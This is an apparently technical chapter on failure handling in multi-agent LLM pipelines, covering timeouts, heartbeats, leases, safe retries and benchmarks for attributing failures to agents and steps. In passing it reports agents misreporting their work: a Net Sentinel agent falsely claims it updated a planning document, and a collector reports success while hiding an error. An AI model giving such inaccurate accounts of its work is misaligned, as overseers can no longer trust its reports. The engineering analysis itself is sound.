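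Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, asked what additional information would let computers reach a common decision. They define a failure detector as a component that gives each computer a list of other computers suspected of having crashed. The list may be wrong and may change. Completeness means that every crashed computer eventually appears on the list and stays there, and accuracy means working computers stay off it. A detector can easily achieve completeness alone by suspecting every computer, or accuracy alone by suspecting none.

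Chandra and Toueg showed that computers can reach a common decision even if their failure detector makes many mistakes, as long as most of the computers keep working and the detector eventually stops suspecting at least one working computer. But the 1985 result implies that nobody can guarantee even this in a system without time limits.

A timeout is a simple failure detector. It is complete, meaning it eventually detects every dead collector, because a dead collector never replies before the limit expires. Its accuracy depends on how long healthy collectors take to reply. If the planner knew that healthy collectors always reply within 20 minutes, it could set a 20-minute limit and never mistake a healthy collector for a dead one. Agents rarely have such a bound, since the same agent may finish one task in 30 seconds and spend an hour on the next.

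A designer can limit how long the collector runs by having the harness stop it after, say, 18 minutes. If replies arrive in less than two minutes, silence after 20 minutes means the collector is no longer running, provided the harness really stopped it.

### Four ways to end up waiting

**A worker stops without reporting.** The collector's process may crash, or its model provider may fail. The software around a worker can often report this immediately. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which one coding-agent session leads several others, called teammates. When a teammate stops, the software notifies the lead and includes the error text if a failed model request ended the teammate's turn. The lead then learns of the failure without waiting for a timeout. This works only while the notifying software is running. After a user resumes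 an interrupted session, the lead may try to message teammates that no longer exist.

Claude Code teams share a list in which each task is pending, in progress or completed, and no teammate can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are completed. Teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed, which blocks the dependent ones. Anthropic still lists this as a limitation in the October 2026 version of the documentation, and advises users to check whether the work is done, then correct the status by hand or have the lead nudge the teammate.

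In the invoice pipeline, all 300 invoices could be in the file while the analyst waits for a status that never changes. This is the reverse of a false success, because the work is done but not reported as complete. Status information can also be wrong in the other direction, since the same documentation warns that a lead sometimes decides the team has finished before all tasks are complete.

**Two agents wait for each other.** Suppose the analyst asks the planner whether 200 invoices cover the full quarter and waits for an answer, but the planner reads no other messages until it receives the analyst's total. Neither agent has failed, but both will wait indefinitely. This is a deadlock. An orchestrator that records which agent is waiting for which can detect it without a timeout, because the record contains a loop.

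An agent can also wait for someone who doesn't know it is waiting. Joshi points out that a request for human approval waits forever if nobody is watching, and recommends that unattended runs immediately refuse actions that need approval. One of Net Sentinel's agents asked its user the same question at every scheduled check for two days, because each check began with a fresh context that held no record of the earlier question. In the simulated company that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent that waited for Alex Turner ran for another 22 minutes after its misdirected message and completed none of its task.

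**An agent repeats steps until its budget runs out.** In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, an agent had to look up car prices, but all three of its tools denied access. Its reasoning included the words "perhaps we cannot get data. Could stop." But it kept sending slightly different requests until it ran out of turns. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest series had 12 retries. Such an agent looks busy from the outside until a limit on turns, tokens, money or time ends the run.

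### How long to wait

A shorter timeout produces more false alarms, while a longer one delays the detection of dead workers. Suppose a pipeline makes 50 independent calls to workers in each run, with a timeout of 20 minutes. If 1% of healthy calls take longer than that, the probability of at least one false alarm in a run is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

| Limit | Healthy calls that exceed it | Runs with at least one false alarm | Time until the planner notices a dead worker |
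|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1% | 39.5% | 20 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 0.1% | 4.9% | 60 minutes |

The chance that an expired limit means a crash also depends on how often workers crash. If workers crash on 1% of calls, about half of the expired limits at 20 minutes are false alarms, compared with about 9% at 60 minutes. If they crash on only 0.1% of calls, about 91% of the expired limits at 20 minutes are false alarms. A planner that treats every expired limit as a crash will therefore be wrong about a larger share of them when workers are more reliable.

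Slow calls are rarely independent. An overloaded model provider slows many calls at once, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs. If the planner then restarts every slow worker, it sends the overloaded provider even more requests.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers, so the planner doesn't need to give up at the first time limit. After 20 minutes, it could check the collector's file or ask for a status report, and give up only after 60 minutes. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, also responds in stages. After 20 seconds of silence, it normally shows the user that it is waiting, and it reconnects or gives up only much later. In tests where a reply started 30 seconds late or stalled for 60 seconds, Crewroom kept waiting and received the answer without resending the request. Some other harnesses treat about 30 seconds of silence as a failure and would have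 interrupted the stalled replies.

The waiting side can also cause a false alarm. Joshi lists cases in which a computer was asleep during the time allowed for a reply, or in which a harness's own slow program blocked it and the harness recorded the delay as the provider failing to respond.

### Timeouts inside timeouts

While handling the planner's call, the collector calls the invoicing service, and each call can have its own time limit. Suppose the planner waits 20 minutes, while the collector allows five minutes for each page request and tries each page up to three times. If page two hangs every time, the collector stops trying after 15 minutes and can still report the problem. If page three also hangs every time, the collector needs 30 minutes, but the planner stops waiting after 20. The planner therefore gets a timeout instead of a message naming both missing pages.

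A shared deadline avoids this. A timeout is a length of time that each party starts counting for itself, whereas a deadline is a fixed time that can be sent with the task. If the planner asks for a reply by 14:20, the collector can stop retrying at 14:18 and report that it has 100 records from page one and no answer for page two. This partial report is more useful than a full one that arrives after the planner has moved on.

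When several layers of a system retry a failed request, the attempts multiply. Joshi tested Crewroom with a relay that answered every request with an overload error. One layer made three attempts per round, and another ran six rounds, so Crewroom sent 18 requests. The chat window never showed more than "try 2 of 10", and the log recorded only three attempts.

The window also displayed the wrong stop time. The displayed time was ten minutes after the start, but a separate cap on the number of rounds ended the attempt after about 260 seconds. An orchestrator that set its own limit by the displayed time would have kept waiting for about five minutes after the harness had stopped. In another mode, where the provider never answered, Crewroom displayed nothing for the first 300 seconds and still had not ended the attempt when the test finished at 1,000 seconds.

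Joshi built Crewroom, wrote the 30-item checklist for the assessment and scored it without a second rater. Eleven items held, 14 did not and five went untested. Most scenarios ran only once, against a scripted provider. The faults are believable because a developer has little reason to invent them in their own product, but the study can't show how common they are in other harnesses.

### An expired timeout doesn't show what happened

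A command may keep running after its timeout expires. In one test, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and completed its change. In three other tests, Joshi interrupted a command from the keyboard, and Crewroom reported it as "aborted before completion", but the command finished every time. An agent that relied on either message would have been wrong about the state of the environment. Similarly, a planner that expects the harness to stop a collector after 18 minutes could wrongly assume that the collector has stopped.

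*RetryBench* (2026), a test of how agents respond to timeouts, distinguishes three states a call may be in when its timeout expires. It may have failed before doing anything, it may still be running, or it may have finished without its effect being visible yet. A retry completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two. An agent can't always tell these cases apart by looking for the effect, because it may find nothing in all three.

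*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) includes a test tool that publishes posts on social networks. A new post on Weibo can take up to three minutes to appear in the list of posts. If the call times out and the agent checks the list ten seconds later, it may find nothing and publish a duplicate.

*RetryBench* judges a decision by the evidence the agent had. It replays the agent's choice in every hidden situation that fits this evidence. A retry that works in one situation but would have caused a duplicate in another doesn't count as justified. An agent that never retries also loses marks, because it leaves tasks unfinished even when a safe retry is available.

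A replacement collector can safely read the invoices again, but saving them again can cause errors. Suppose the first collector saved all 300 before its reply was lost, and the replacement adds the same 300 to the file. The analyst would then report $600,000. The file would still meet the postcondition "the file contains 300 different invoices" because each invoice appears twice, so the check must also require exactly 300 rows.

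### Heartbeats show life, not progress

A heartbeat is a short message that a worker sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The planner can set a time limit on the gap between heartbeats instead of on the whole task. If the collector sends one every minute and the planner reacts when three in a row are missing, the planner detects a crash within about three minutes, even if the task could take an hour.

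Heartbeats, which are regular signals that a call is still running, ease the trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose each call sends one every minute, and an alarm goes off after three in a row are missed. If 1% of heartbeats are lost at random, a run with 50 hour-long calls has about a 0.3% chance of a false alarm. Network problems tend to lose several messages in a row, so the real rate would be higher.

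The program that sends the heartbeat may keep working when the agent doesn't. Net Sentinel describes an agent that received no messages from the chat service Telegram for eight days because someone had left a test setting on. Its process was running and it passed every health check. Agents that are deadlocked or stuck in a loop can also keep sending heartbeats.

| Situation | Do heartbeats continue? | What would reveal the problem |
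|---|---|---|
| The collector has crashed | No | The missing heartbeats |
| The collector has finished, but the task is unmarked | Possibly | The contents of the file |
| The analyst and the planner wait for each other | Yes | A record of who is waiting for whom |
| The collector repeats a failing request | Yes | A count of saved invoices that has stopped rising |

A progress signal has to measure the task itself. If an agent is adding invoices to a file, the signal could be the number of different invoices there, which doesn't rise when the agent is stuck in a loop, even though the number of steps does.

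The planner should also take this number from the file, because an agent's own progress report can be false. In Net Sentinel, a "heartbeat" is a scheduled session in which an agent reads its inbox and updates a task list. During one heartbeat, an agent marked a task complete and noted that it had added a colleague's contribution to a planning document. But it had only thanked the colleague and cleared the message from the inbox.

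### Leases

A lease gives a worker the right to a task or a file for a limited time, and the worker has to renew it to keep working. If the worker dies, the lease expires and another worker can take over. The planner doesn't need to know whether the first worker is dead.

But a collector that was only slow may resume writing to a file that now belongs to its replacement. The lease protects the file only if something checks the lease at each write. In the design Joshi describes for a harness's log, the harness checks the expiry time at every write. The alternative is a lock without an expiry time, which can remain in place after its owner has terminated.

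A lease doesn't solve the problem of the unmarked task. When the lease expires, the next collector would fetch all 300 invoices again unless it checked the file first.

### Retrying safely

A retry makes sense only if the next attempt might go differently. Joshi's harness never retries a request that failed because of a wrong login or faulty content. After other errors, it waits progressively longer between attempts, from half a second to about 32 seconds, with a random variation so that many programs don't all retry at once. The agents that Iannillo and colleagues examined, by contrast, treated lasting faults as temporary.

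If an action changes something, an idempotency key prevents duplicates only when every attempt carries the same key. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's identity, the kind of action, its content and a time interval. Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes a new request for each attempt, so a retry may be worded differently and no longer match the original key. A replacement collector would also produce a new key under Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues' formula, because it has a different identity. An orchestrator can avoid both problems by creating one key per action and giving that key to every worker that attempts the action.

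Some services ignore such keys. For these cases, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* instructs agents to look for the effect of the earlier attempt and to wait out any documented delay before concluding that there was none. An agent should never repeat an irreversible action without confirming that the earlier attempt had no effect. If it can't confirm this, it should ask a person or report the outcome as uncertain.

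On the social network X, the agent has only this last option, because the paper's publishing tool ignores keys there and the tool for listing posts doesn't cover X. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues note that even where the agent can check, two nearly simultaneous attempts can create a duplicate if the service doesn't support keys.

An agent that retries an action also needs a record of the earlier attempt. Wang and colleagues report that some current frameworks can restore an agent to a saved state from which it repeats actions it has already carried out, including payments. Joshi recommends logging each action before it starts, so that after a crash the harness can send the model a message that the outcome is unknown and that it should check the outcome before repeating the action. Crewroom did this correctly in all three tests in which Joshi killed it in the middle of a command.

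### Wrong results that arrive in time

If a collector never replies, the failure surfaces only when the timeout expires, unless a notification, heartbeat or other check reveals it sooner. A timeout won't reveal a fault in a collector that promptly delivers 200 invoices. The experiment by Iannillo and colleagues included both kinds of fault, so it gives an idea of how many damaged runs a timeout would reveal.

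The researchers studied the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. To choose realistic faults, they had a language model classify 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects. They then injected faults in the proportions these discussions suggested. Explicit errors made up 71.2%, wrong or malformed content 19.1%, and late or missing replies 9.7%. Users may never report wrong results they don't notice, so the share of wrong content could be higher in real use.

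The experiment used 25 tasks, two open-weight models (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B) and three agent frameworks. It included 450 runs with the fault injector active, each limited to 3,000 seconds.

Only 30 of these 450 runs failed to finish, 20 with the larger model (18 of them timeouts) and 10 with the smaller one. The other 420 finished, but usually with much worse results. Among runs that finished both with and without the injected faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.26 to 3.53 out of 10. Somebody who looked only for unfinished runs would have found one in 15 of the runs with faults, and some of those had nothing to do with the faults, since nine of the 450 comparable runs without faults didn't finish either.

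A low score doesn't always mean that the agent misled its user. One agent scored zero even though it said it couldn't reach a map service and offered to try another approach. The experiment therefore shows that damaged runs mostly end on time, but not how many of them end silently. It also tested only single agents, and its faults did not include partial results, such as results with a missing page.

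A timeout can also cause a wrong result later in the pipeline. If the request for page two times out and the collector's wrapper replaces it with an empty list, the analyst receives 200 invoices on time, but none from page two. Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case in a public collection of failed runs. In 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the harness issued a final answer that no agent had written.

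Strict deadlines may encourage agents to substitute partial results for complete ones, because a collector that must deliver something by 14:20 can always deliver the pages it has. A planner that sets a deadline should therefore also specify what the collector must send if time runs out, including a list of the missing pages.

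## How a late failure is traced to its cause

When a total turns out to be wrong or a run ends in a timeout, somebody has to find the step that caused it. The search usually starts where the problem became visible, but the agent that acted there may have done nothing wrong. In the invoice example, the trace looks like this:

| Step | Agent | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the collector for all 300 invoices |
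| 2 | Collector | Requests page one and receives 100 records |
| 3 | Collector | Requests page two and receives an error message |
| 4 | Collector | Requests page three, receives 100 records and saves 200 in a file |
| 5 | Collector | Reports "invoices collected" |
| 6 | Planner | Passes the file to the analyst |
| 7 | Analyst | Adds up the file and gets $200,000 |
| 8 | Verifier | Repeats the addition and approves it |
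| 9 | Writer | Gives $200,000 as the quarter's total |

The collector left the error message out of its report, and four steps later the writer copied the wrong total it had received. Someone who knows that the correct total is $300,000 may blame the writer, because the wrong figure appears in the writer's text.

A timeout can mislead in the same way. Suppose the verifier checks for 300 invoices and rejects the file because it has only 200. The analyst adds up the same 200 again, and the verifier rejects them again, until the run reaches its time limit. Someone who starts from the last entry might raise the limit or blame the verifier, the only agent that detected the problem.

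In their study of long-horizon agents, Wang and colleagues measured how long before a visible failure its cause occurred. In 88 failed runs of two kinds of multi-agent system, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Of all 95 failed runs they analysed, 68 contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. A Claude model annotated the traces, and no human annotators repeated the work.

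A label for the visible failure doesn't identify the cause either. In the study, 44 runs had the MAST label for incorrect verification, but they had started to go wrong in five ways: a bad decision, an invented fact, a garbled handoff, a misread observation or a defective brief.

### Naming the agent and the step

Researchers call tracing a failure to its cause "failure attribution" and divide it into two tasks, identifying the responsible agent and identifying the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the question, and these traces average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system with five hand-designed agents, and average about 52 steps.

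Who&When defines an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. This hypothetical correction replaces the agent's action with a correct one, keeps the earlier steps unchanged, and lets the later steps adapt. If several errors meet this test, the earliest is the decisive one.

In the invoice run, an accurate report at step 5 would have let the planner request page two again, and retrying page two at step 4 might also have worked. Writing $300,000 at step 9 would also have produced a correct report, so the rule that the earliest error counts helps avoid blaming the writer. Two people could disagree about whether step 4 or step 5 was decisive, but both would name the collector. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is the coarser measure because a method can name the wrong step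 and still name the right agent.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 runs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. Language models did poorly. The best accuracy that Zhang and colleagues obtained was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred.

### What the best methods achieve

Those two figures are averages over tests in which the model saw the correct answer to the original question and tests in which it didn't. Having the answer matters because an investigator who knows that the total should be $300,000 can see that $100,000 is missing and look for the step where it disappeared. To an investigator without that figure, steps 5 to 9 look like a successful run.

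*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions on 220 failed runs of three systems, one of which has a single agent. In the main method, an agent searches the trace for relevant entries. A second method also reruns the system from a suspected step to test whether changing that step would have helped.

| Method and material | Correct answer available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
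|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | In half of the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | No | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | No | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| DCFA, short Who&When traces | Yes | Not reported | 44.8% |
| DCFA, Magentic-One traces | Yes | Not reported | 20.7% |

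The last two rows come from another group's paper, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and are averages over six models. The best results for a single model were 53.2% with DeepSeek-R1 on the short traces and 24.1% with GPT-5 on the long ones. The short traces are easier to begin with, since a random guess among nine steps would be right about 11% of the time.

DCFA first has a model list every suspicious step and draw a graph of the dependencies between steps. The model connects an earlier step to a later one only if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then uses the graph to propose a decisive error. A smaller model follows the connections in both directions and estimates how much closer the final result would come to the correct answer if the agents had acted correctly up to each point. DCFA doesn't rerun the system with these corrections,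 so the estimates are only the model's predictions. It also needs the correct answer, which an operator investigating a real report may not have.

In the DCFA paper, step accuracy improves over the strongest earlier method by 12.5 percentage points on the short traces and 4.0 on the long ones. The improvement of "up to 8.27%" claimed in the abstract is the average of these two gains, not the maximum.

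*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) generates no text, and reports better step accuracy than methods that prompt a language model, in 79% less time than the fastest of them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy among the methods it compares on both parts of Who&When, but still finds step accuracy markedly lower than agent accuracy.

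Early errors can be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues located 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, where most of this system's decisive errors occurred.

A flaw in the Who&When labels affects all scores on the Magentic-One traces. Wang and colleagues found that the labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25 runs that ended with a harness-written answer after the content-filter stop described earlier. Those agents may have made real mistakes earlier, but a method that reported how these runs ended would get no credit.

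Model judges can disagree about a failure even when they see the correct answer. Ma and colleagues, who developed MAESTRO, gave three models the same final responses, correct answers and list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a response was broadly right but disagreed on the type of failure, as with the polite refusal described earlier. They also had trouble recognising crashes and timeouts because they had no record of how the run had ended. A judge could mistake a run for a success if it had found the correct answer but never stopped reviewing it. The experiment tested only the type of failure, and the judges would have needed the rest of the trace to name the agent or step responsible.

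### What a trace has to record

The Who&When dataset records each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. When they kept only the outputs in their own traces, accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in identifying the step where the error occurred fell from 30% to 17%.

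The invoice trace at the start of this section has the same gap. Step 5 contains the collector's two words, but the table doesn't show whether the planner could also see the error message. If it could, the planner shares the blame.

| What to record | What it would settle in the invoice run |
|---|---|
| An identifier, sender and receiver for each message | Whether the analyst worked from the file the planner sent or from an older one |
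| The full input to each agent | Whether the planner ever had the error message |
| Each tool call with its status and output | Whether page two returned an error or an empty list |
| The evidence behind each decision | Whether the verifier had looked at anything besides the file |
| The environment state before and after each action | How many invoices the service and the file held at the time |

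The tracing tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues covers much of this. It gives each message an identifier and records the sender, the receiver, a short preview and a checksum of the content. It logs sending and receiving as separate, linked events, so an investigator can tell whether a missing message was never sent or got lost. However, the main fields the researchers list don't include the environment state.

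An operator can't always reconstruct that state later. If the service holds 310 invoices a week after the report, some may be new, so the operator can't tell from that total how many the collector should have found. Recording the service's own count at steps 1 and 5 would make this clear.

### Failures with several causes

Some failures require more than one mistake. The wrong invoice total required both the collector's omission and a verifier that didn't count the invoices, and correcting either would have prevented it. Under Who&When's rule, the collector is at fault because it acted first. Chen and colleagues instead define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch an error, the decisive step is the one where that agent misses it. Under their rule, the verifier would therefore be at fault if its job included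 checking that the file was complete. Both answers are correct under their own definitions, so a method that gave the same answer on both benchmarks could score well on one and badly on the other.

Other failures need more than one correction. Suppose the collector misses page two and the analyst also counts one invoice twice, for a total of $201,000. Correcting only the collector gives $301,000, and correcting only the analyst gives $200,000. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs, although in eight of these the second fault was in the harness.

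The DCFA paper defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. In one of its examples, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a short computer program. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language at step 8, and the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9. An assistant then made up a solution from them at step 12, which DCFA identifies as the decisive error.

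DCFA's measure of improvement may favour late steps. DCFA corrects the steps in order and credits each one with the improvement it adds to the earlier corrections. If only an exactly correct answer counts as an improvement, the last necessary correction gets all the credit. In the $201,000 example, all the credit would go to removing the analyst's one duplicated invoice and none to restoring the collector's 100 missing ones.

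*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption that each failure has one correct attribution. It evaluates models against several perspectives on the same failure, and reports that they do well when sampled repeatedly. This test is more forgiving than naming one step, so the results don't show that the low scores on Who&When were wrong. But the test is closer to what a developer needs. For example, if the invoice pipeline's developer fixed only the collector, the verifier would still approve the next incomplete file.

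### Redoing only the affected work

Finding an error doesn't help much if the repair leaves its consequences in place. Agents responded to a suspected problem in 34 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the fault often lay in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again.

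Dittany, a system by Sun and colleagues, tries to redo only the affected work. Before a run, it derives from the user's request what each subtask must deliver and which conditions the result must meet, and it records which subtasks use which results. When a result fails a check, Dittany first tries to correct the action that produced it, using the existing inputs. If those inputs are inadequate, it adds or changes subtasks, then rechecks the work that depends on them. It doesn't need to identify the source of the failure or know the correct answer.

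In the over-budget travel plan, Dittany kept the route and the transport, searched for more lodging and found some for $1,980, which brought the total within the budget. For the invoices, a similar repair would keep pages one and three, fetch page two, and redo the sum, the check and the final report.

Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 9,000 tasks in 30 applications. It completed 84.8% correctly, compared with 58.0% without repair. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and repeating everything after it raised the rate only to 58.2%. The best of the four alternatives, in which the system writes a critique of its failed attempt and tries again, reached 63.5%. Dittany used about 18% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than running without repair, but fewer than any of the alternatives.

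Dittany needed the wider repairs to improve accuracy. When it could correct only the current action, accuracy was 52.5%, lower than with no repair. With only the wider repairs, accuracy was 69.2%, but the cost was higher than with both kinds of repair.

Some of the gain came from meeting requirements that an application had missed nearly every time. One stock-analysis application omitted or miscalculated a required measure of price volatility in 279 of its 300 tasks. With Dittany, 276 of those 279 tasks succeeded. In one of them, Dittany calculated the measure from prices the agents had already collected.

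Repair can also make results worse. With Dittany, the applications failed 431 tasks that they had completed correctly without it, and accuracy fell in four of the 30 applications. Dittany's checks missed about a fifth of the runs that contained a failure, and about 12% of its alarms were false.

Dittany can also repair only what its conditions cover. If the planner had asked for "the quarter's invoices" without giving a number, and the invoicing service hadn't reported a total, a file of 200 genuine invoices would have passed every condition.
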